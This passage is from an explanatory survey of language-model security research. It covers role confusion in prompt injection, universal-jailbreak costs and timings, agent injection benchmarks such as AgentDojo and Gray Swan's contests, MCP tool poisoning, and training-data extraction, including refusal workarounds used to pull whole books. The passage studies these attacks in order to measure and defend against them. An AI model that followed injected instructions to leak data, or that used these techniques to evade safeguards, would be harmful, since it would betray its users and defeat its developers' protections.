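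This style experiment is the best causal evidence in the study because the researchers changed the wording themselves and kept the argument fixed. The rewriting may have altered other things, such as how confident the text sounded, but the drop was so large in every model tested that phrasing was very likely responsible. The experiment doesn't establish why phrasing has this effect. Ye and colleagues propose that the model mistakes the forgery for its own thoughts, and they rely on the probes to support that explanation.

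The evidence from the probes is correlational. Across 626 jailbreak attempts, some in the original style and some rewritten, the success rate rose from 9% where the forgery scored lowest as reasoning to 90% where it scored highest. In another test, an agent had to summarise web pages containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers presented the same command in 212 ways, some of which described it as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest.

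Making a command look like the user's might also make it more noticeable or more obviously relevant to the task, and either could raise the success rate without any confusion about roles. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that, among commands presented with the user named as the source, those with higher user scores still succeeded more often. A more direct test would be to change the model's internal representations but not the text, and see whether its behaviour changed.

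A signal that researchers can read inside a model is not always one that the model uses, so there is good reason to test whether changing the signal changes the model's decision. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran this test on a different signal, a model's internal judgement of whether a proposed answer is correct. They could read this signal in a Llama model, but strengthening or weakening it left the model's decision practically unchanged. In a Gemma model, the same kind of intervention did change the decision.

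Role tags seem to influence models, but text that imitates another role can often outweigh them. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed identical malicious text in a user's message, a tool's description and a tool's output. Models' compliance changed with the channel, which would not happen if the source of a text had no influence. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. That goes further than their measurements, because a model could keep information about the tag in a form that the probes miss.

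Ye and colleagues tested only models from 2025. The probes need access to a model's internals, so the team could use them on only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Developers have since trained newer models heavily against prompt injection, and the study can't show whether that training made them better at recognising roles or only at recognising attacks.

### Text that claims to come from a tool

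In Kawada and Kellis's main experiments, models solved problems after seeing an often incorrect answer from an outside source. For instance, a model might be asked for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after a calculator returns 137. All nine models in the arithmetic tests, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, adopted wrong answers more often when they came from a tool than when they came from a user. This is further evidence that a text's official role affects what a model does with it.

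All nine models also adopted a wrong number more often when the user said their calculator had shown it than when the user presented the same number as a personal belief. The median difference was about 18 percentage points, even though both versions were just sentences typed by a user. Which tool the user named made little difference.

Kawada and Kellis distinguish between a text's stated origin, its position in the conversation, and its provable origin. If a model judges origin only from text that an attacker can write, the attacker gets whatever extra trust the model gives to tools. A cryptographic code attached to genuine tool output would fix this if software outside the model checks the code.

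The models in the study used incorrect tool results even when they were able to detect the errors. On logic problems, they often rejected an incorrect solution when asked only to check it. But they adopted between 93% and 100% of these rejected solutions when the same text arrived as a supposed tool result while they were solving the problem.

These experiments concern wrong answers rather than harmful commands, and trusting a calculator is usually sensible, so they don't show that a model will forward a company's files because an email claims to be tool output. They are more relevant to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund agent. If that agent behaves like the models tested here, a claim that an approval system has already checked the payment would probably make the agent more likely to accept a false approval.

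### How hard current safeguards are to break

Many testers measure resistance by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, UK AISI had found one in every system it had tested. According to the UK government, the time its testers needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says this increase applied only to certain categories of request. Davies reports that it took five hours to unlock misuse in biology and ten minutes to unlock other harmful content.

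These hours also don't measure how long an ordinary attacker would need. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections during testing. An outsider with the same skills would probably take longer. But anyone who obtains a copy of a universal jailbreak can use it without having to find one themselves, until the developer blocks it.

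The results from 2026 don't show a steady rise in the time required. In the spring, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. This is the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with a model. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported. Attackers may not always need experts, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks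 against the best-defended systems.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. It built a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques and ran the same attacks on four models. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with the toolkit was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

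This is consistent with AISI's success against GPT-5.6, because AISI's experts attacked pre-release versions and OpenAI then blocked the attacks they reported. FAR.AI's toolkit also represents an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an experienced attacker who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence about the weakest models than about the strongest, since a model that withstands easy, well-known techniques might still be vulnerable to an expert.

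Developers often test their models without the filters that surround them in a product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, without these filters, GPT-5.6 Sol resists attackers who adapt over a conversation about as well as GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI had put much of its effort into the surrounding safeguards and spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

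The model's own resistance to jailbreaks improved more with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test relevant to Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models only memorise attacks. Half of the fixed prompts in its jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers unlike those used in training. This suggests that Astra learned more than how to recognise known attacks, although OpenAI built both the attackers and the model.

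In 2026, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the closely related Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Such findings depend on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after it became available in June, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

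OpenAI separately reports results for indirect injection attempts by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%, so about one in 480 succeeded. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and many users' assistants may read the same planted text.

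## Controlled tests of attacks through connected tools

OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about one successful indirect injection in 480 attempts, depends on what OpenAI counts as an attempt and as a success. Researchers usually test an agent by giving it an ordinary task and a set of tools, planting an attacker's text where the agent will read it, and checking what the agent does. Small choices in this procedure can greatly change the score.

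### Where an attack can fail

An attack on the mailbox assistant has to get through five stages: retrieval, reading, planning, the tool call and its effect. The application has to fetch the attacker's email, which it may never do if the employee asks only about tomorrow's meetings. The model then reads the email along with everything else in the context window, perhaps fifty other messages. When it plans its next step, it may ignore the planted sentence, warn the employee about it, or treat it as part of the job. In the last case, it still has to write working calls, which means finding the right sales figures and copying the outside address correctly. Finally, the application has to run the calls, and it may refuse to send files outside the company or ask the employee first.

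The attacker can't tell these failures apart, because no figures arrive in each case. The difference should still matter to the company, because a model that read the sentence and ignored it resisted the attack, while a model that garbled the address would have leaked the figures if it had been more competent.

Testers usually make sure that the agent reaches the attacker's text. For the browser tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack. The score therefore measures how likely an attack is to succeed once the agent has read it, which is higher than the chance that any given malicious email does harm.

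According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the company optimises its test attacks to be as strong as possible, then tries them on many different conversation histories. The simulated attacker's job is harder because it doesn't know what a conversation contains, so an injection has to work on whatever private information is there.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

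In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated four settings: an office suite with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. They filled each with invented data and gave the agent working tools, 70 in all, to read and change it. They wrote 97 tasks that a user might set and 27 goals that an attacker might have, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting to produce 629 test cases. The office suite, for instance, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases.

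In one of those cases, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day, and the attacker wants the agent to find a security code in the user's email and send it to an outside address. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded which tool calls each user task needs so that they could put the attacker's text in something the agent has to read. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks separately whether it answered the question correctly and whether the security code went to the attacker. The researchers avoided a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

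An earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, gave the model a single malicious tool output. In AgentDojo, the agent has to choose its own tool calls, up to 18 in the longest tasks, and also finish the user's task.

AgentDojo reports three scores: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate, which here means the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's whole goal. The table gives results for five of the ten models in the original study, all of them now old.

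| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Debenedetti and colleagues report margins of error of up to about four percentage points. They calculated these as if the test cases were independent, but the cases reuse the same 27 goals, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

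The task scores are included because an agent that does nothing would never carry out an attack. Command R+ almost never did what the attacker wanted, but it also failed at three quarters of its ordinary tasks. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus nearly matched GPT-4o on ordinary tasks but did what the attacker wanted about a quarter as often.

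*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that researchers using AgentDojo can check whether an agent is able to carry out the attacker's goal by running that goal on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent still fails, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that it resists injection.

The averages also combine cases with very different success rates. Against GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled a large part of what the tools returned. Attacks never achieved one goal in the travel setting, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack even if the user's data leaked.

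The wording of the injection made the largest difference. Three phrasings from earlier work or common use succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases against GPT-4o, while a message that presented the injected task as an important request from the user succeeded in 47.7%. This fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that commands resembling the user's own text succeed more often. Using the correct names of the user and the model raised the success rate by only two percentage points over a version with neither name, but getting either name wrong cut the success rate by about half. Injections near the end of a tool's output succeeded most often, in up to 70% of cases.

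Testing only the older phrasings would have made GPT-4o seem fairly safe. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, tasks and defences. It had grown to more than 900 pairings by June 2026, and researchers still use it. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four settings.

AgentDojo can't measure how much harm a successful attack would do to a real company. Its data is invented, its agents have whatever tools the designers gave them, and no employee has to approve payments. A real email assistant might have fewer permissions than AgentDojo's agent, or access to every file the company owns. The designers also invented the attacker's goals, including making a stranger book an expensive hotel, which would benefit few thieves.

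### Tool descriptions and skill files

AgentDojo's attacks arrive in the output of a tool that the agent has already called. An attacker can also plant instructions before the agent calls the tool. Many applications connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a server supplies a list of tools with a description of each. These descriptions go into the context window, so an attacker who publishes a server can write instructions in them. The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning".

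In the mailbox example, the company might connect a currency converter whose description lists an unrelated action, such as reading a private file, as a required step. The model reads the description before it calls any tool, so it may carry out the harmful action with the assistant's trusted tools, and the converter may never run.

*MCPTox* (2025) is a benchmark for injections in tool descriptions that uses real MCP servers instead of simulated ones. When *MCPTox* moved injections written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, the success rate fell sharply. An attacker would write new text to suit descriptions, so the drop doesn't show that they are safer. But a good score on AgentDojo, which tests injections in tool outputs, can't replace a test of tool descriptions.

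Skill files are even harder to defend. A skill is a long set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a form or processing a payment. A model could in principle learn never to follow instructions in an email, but it can't apply the same rule to a skill, because it has to follow the skill's instructions to use it.

*Skill-Inject* (2026) tests agents with 23 skills for document processing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. It uses 30 "obvious" injections, which ask for something so harmful that no agent should do it, and 41 "contextual" ones, which may be legitimate depending on the circumstances. Pairing these with real tasks produces 202 test cases, of which 76 are obvious and 126 contextual. The weakest attacker in the tests can insert one line into the body of a skill, a stronger one can add a script,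 and the strongest can also change the skill's description.

In the contextual cases, whether an instruction is harmful depends on the circumstances. Suppose a skill tells the agent to copy finished documents to an outside server. The same instruction could be a sensible backup if the company rents the server, or theft if an attacker does. An agent that always obeys will leak documents, but one that always refuses will be useless to companies that wanted the backup. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund agent had the same problem with claims of approval.

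Newer benchmarks also bring this difficulty into tool outputs. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks in shopping, on the code-hosting site GitHub and in daily life. Some of the instructions the agent finds in other people's content are helpful, so it can't do well by ignoring every instruction that didn't come from its user.

### Public competitions

Researchers who write their own attacks can test only the ones they think of. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, an online contest in which members of the public competed for money by attacking agents. It was run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In one successful direct injection, a participant acting as a user persuaded an AI medical assistant to call a tool without authorisation and reveal another patient's records.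 The contest also covered misinformation, malicious code and jailbreaks that used images.

Later contests focused on indirect injection. Gray Swan ran them with several large developers, the UK AI Security Institute and a US government centre for AI standards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Participants tried to make agents take irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

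*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which participants tried to make 13 models from nine companies carry out 37 harmful behaviours, split across two waves in two weeks. To keep participants from all targeting the same model, the organisers gave the models random names that differed for each participant and made the default choice effectively random.

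The researchers also switched off written reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fair to models without it, which may have changed the results. In Anthropic's later tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Claude Opus 5 followed an injection in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without. In coding tests, reasoning made injections less successful in some cases but more successful in others.

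The organisers counted "chats", in which a participant tries an attack and sees how the agent responds, separately from "submissions". Participants presumably submit the attempts that look promising, so the success rate per submission would be higher than the rate per chat. Comparing contests therefore requires knowing which rate each one reports.

Contestants have an advantage over most real attackers because they see the agent's response at once and can revise their text. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant usually learns only whether the data arrived. Contestants also pursue the organisers' goals, so their attacks can't show what criminals would try to do with the same access. A newer three-week contest, the IPI Black Challenge, removes at least one artificial element by offering prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that developers put around their models.

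### Developers' figures for current models

Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. It removed duplicates and chose 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models, covering 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic published these results for its own models:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
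| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in computer use. The 2024 pattern, in which more capable models were easier to attack, no longer holds in any simple form, since Fable 5.1 was among Anthropic's most capable models and did best in this test.

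Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked, because contestants tailor their text to the model they are attacking, which would make that model look worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1, and an attacker who targeted it would probably succeed more often.

Another of Anthropic's tests, which used Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade, supports this. Gray Swan trained Shade, which learns from its failures, against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios Shade broke at least once. All three models used written reasoning and ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic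 adds against injection.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) |

The models and scenarios stayed the same, and only the attacker improved. Sonnet 5 had been nearly immune, but the improved attacker succeeded in one of every five attempts against it. Opus 5 went from safer than Fable 5.1 to much less safe. Scores against an older attacker therefore can't predict how often the next one will succeed or how the models will rank against it. Anthropic considers this test far more favorable to the attacker than real life, because the attacker, Shade, trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each.

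The model name in the table is slightly misleading because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's filters suspects a cybersecurity or biology risk. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This is encouraging about Fable 5.1, but the filter decided which requests it saw and may have sent the more aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8. Users get both models, so the combined result is the one that applies to them.

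Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better during computer use and browsing. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts when the model operated a computer. In 110 browser environments, attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and 21 of those 29 successes came through older models.

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate roughly 75 times as high, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). Astra's rate a month later was 0.21%, a large improvement on all three. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's figures, because GPT-Red and Shade are different attackers working on different tasks.

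Both companies have since released newer models, so the detailed figures above describe models that are one version old. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 eight days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but refused users' own malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared. A model can evidently get better at resisting injected instructions while becoming more willing to help a user with bad intentions.

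### What happens over many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one attempt. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in 100. If a developer cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%. Even a very low success rate can therefore worry a company whose assistant reads thousands of emails a day.

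Measured success rates can fall far below what the formula predicts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Anthropic's September test of computer use had 14 scenarios, and successful attacks in 11 of them would give 78.6%. The likely explanation is that some scenarios broke easily and three never broke.

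Differences between targets always pull the result down in this way. If half of a group of assistants follow an injection 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts on each assistant, the attacker has got into about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every assistant had followed the injection 1% of the time. Sonnet 5's result against the earlier Shade shows the same effect. At 0.3% per attempt, 200 independent attempts should have broken about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 7.

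Learning from earlier attempts has the opposite effect, making repeated attacks more likely to succeed than unrelated ones. At the 0.67% success rate of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fixed emails, an attacker who sent 45 unrelated emails would have about a 26% chance of at least one success. Their adaptive attacker, also limited to 45 tries per scenario, succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

Anthropic points out that real attackers often don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. But anyone can test attacks against a public product on their own account, where the victim doesn't see the failures, and then send only the version that worked.

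The attempts can also stop being independent when an attacker sends one email to many people, because their assistants may all run on the same model and react in much the same way. If 1,000 assistants each had a separate 1% chance of obeying the email, about ten would obey, and at least one almost certainly would. In the extreme case where they all react identically, there is a 99% chance that none obeys and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, but in the extreme case a developer could see many such emails fail completely before one succeeded everywhere.

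## Experiments on recovering training data and hidden context

The agents in AgentDojo leaked data they had fetched with their tools, such as a security code from a mailbox. A model can also leak text it memorised in training, and researchers have recovered phone numbers, computer code and almost entire novels this way. Leaks of training data involve different attacks and require different defences from leaks of the context window.

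### Why models memorise repeated passages

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a passage, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Training on a passage once usually has little effect on the model's ability to reproduce it. When the same passage appears many times, the adjustments accumulate, and the model may become able to reproduce it exactly.

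In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One page in its training data repeated links to Reddit, some of them hundreds of times. The researchers gave the model the opening that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. Of the 13 links they report on, the largest version of GPT-2 produced all ten that appeared at least 33 times and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none from that opening, but it produced the link that appeared 359 times when given a few more characters. GPT-2's training went through the data about 12 times, so the model was trained on a link with 33 copies roughly 400 times.

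Later work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that memorisation rises with repetition and model size. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. The result depends heavily on how researchers test for memorisation.

### Telling memorisation from a good guess

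A model can produce a phrase from its training data without having memorised it, because many phrases are easy to guess. Researchers therefore look for long matches. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared a large training dataset with news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that to be safe, and 50 tokens (about 37 words) is now the usual minimum for a match.

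Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a stricter test, which compares text a model was trained on with similar text it wasn't. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word. For 10-token continuations, it succeeded on 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. For 50-token continuations, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 others, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

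The same comparison can show whether the model has memorised a particular passage. The passage's score is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. With N unseen passages for comparison, the researcher calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, p is 1/1,000. A researcher who calls a passage memorised only when p is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag an unseen passage at most 1% of the time. This limit holds only if the comparison passages are unseen and otherwise resemble the tested one.

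Without such a comparison, researchers can mistake text produced by a well-chosen prompt for text the model has memorised. Researchers using one earlier technique search for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen text, and treat success as proof of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about the shots you don't take. They then got the same model to produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, which it could not have memorised because he made it in 2026, long after the model was trained.

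### Text that an attacker can find without already having it

Nasr and colleagues call a passage discoverable if the model completes it when given its true beginning, and extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt that produces it. A publisher checking whether a model has memorised a novel can test for discoverable text because it already has the novel, but a thief looking for unknown phone numbers can get only those that are extractable.

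For years, far less text seemed extractable than discoverable. Carlini and colleagues verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, whereas tests that prompted models with the beginnings of training passages suggested that many had memorised about 1% of their data. Nasr and colleagues found that most of this gap came from the difficulty of checking outputs by hand. They prompted open models with short snippets of Wikipedia and automatically searched the public training data for matches. A billion tokens of output from each model contained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens, depending on the model.

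When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the openings of passages it had already reproduced for them, it completed only 3.5% word for word. A chatbot that fails to complete a passage may therefore still have memorised it, and an attacker may be able to extract it another way.

Recovering memorised text also depends on the number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code*, because the model gave those parts higher probabilities than anything in a later book by the same author. Many of these probabilities were still minute. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Only 12.3% of the novel would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and Cooper and colleagues call text "extractable" only if it passes a limit of this kind.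 Even the 12.3% figure overstates what an attacker could recover, because the test supplied 50 tokens of the novel before each continuation.

### Early extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In their main attack on GPT-2, which didn't require access to its training data, Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with the model, then looked for passages to which it assigned a much higher probability than expected. One check compared the model's probability for a passage with how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. Such a program can't shrink a random identifier much, so if GPT-2 assigns the identifier a high probability, the identifier was probably in its training data.

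The researchers selected 1,800 samples and, with OpenAI's help, checked them against the training data, which contained 604 of them. The best combination of methods was right 67% of the time. The samples included contact details for 16 private individuals and an identifier that appeared on only one training page. From one snippet of code, the researchers recovered all 1,450 lines of the file. All of the recovered text came from the public web, although some of the pages had since been taken down.

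When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT random snippets of text to continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages that they could match to public web text. They then found a repetitive prompt that made it drop its chatbot style and produce memorised text about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

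The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. In December, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such prompts as possible violations of OpenAI's terms. Blocking the prompt doesn't remove the training text from the model's weights, but the attack seems to have worked unusually well on that one model. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini resisted a newer version of the attack. The paper also cites a test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in which only 0.35% of the tokens produced after the model stopped repeating were verbatim training data.

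### Whole books from production models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers tried random variations of the instruction until one worked. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

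| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These figures count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, which the models couldn't plausibly have produced by guessing. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

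Harry Potter is far from typical. Most runs recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the researchers mostly chose books that a Llama model was already known to have memorised heavily. They also tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusals, because it stopped at the end of the first chapter but produced more when the researchers restarted from the opening of each later chapter.

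Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies in September 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app. The method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. All four models are now old, and the study can't show how much text the method would extract from their successors.

### Fine-tuning that brings memorised text back

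In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that training a model to be a well-behaved chatbot hides memorised text without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries from 81 copyrighted books excluded from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest verbatim passage from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which the models must have learned earlier.

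The paper's best-known claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who also worked on the study of production models, considers this figure invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The figure counts any run of five words that matches the book and combines matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The summaries in the prompts also supply names, events and their order, so a model could rebuild many short phrases from them. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead, it still scored 19.4% on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper says they should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, to see how high a score guesswork alone can produce.

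The paper's breakdown by length supports much of this criticism. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But those long runs covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's outputs, and Cooper accepts that long passages are genuine. Fine-tuning evidently can bring back memorised text, and a great deal of it for a few books, but the 85–90% figure does not reliably measure how much.

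The method also makes little sense as a way to pirate a book, because the attacker needs a copy to write the summaries. Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o cost about $11,500 for all 81 books, or roughly $140 per book.

### Private data used in fine-tuning

Companies' fine-tuning data is more likely to be confidential than a famous novel, but researchers have studied it less. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of extracting training data from task bots (chatbots built for specific jobs). These bots learn from example conversations, which could include customers' details.

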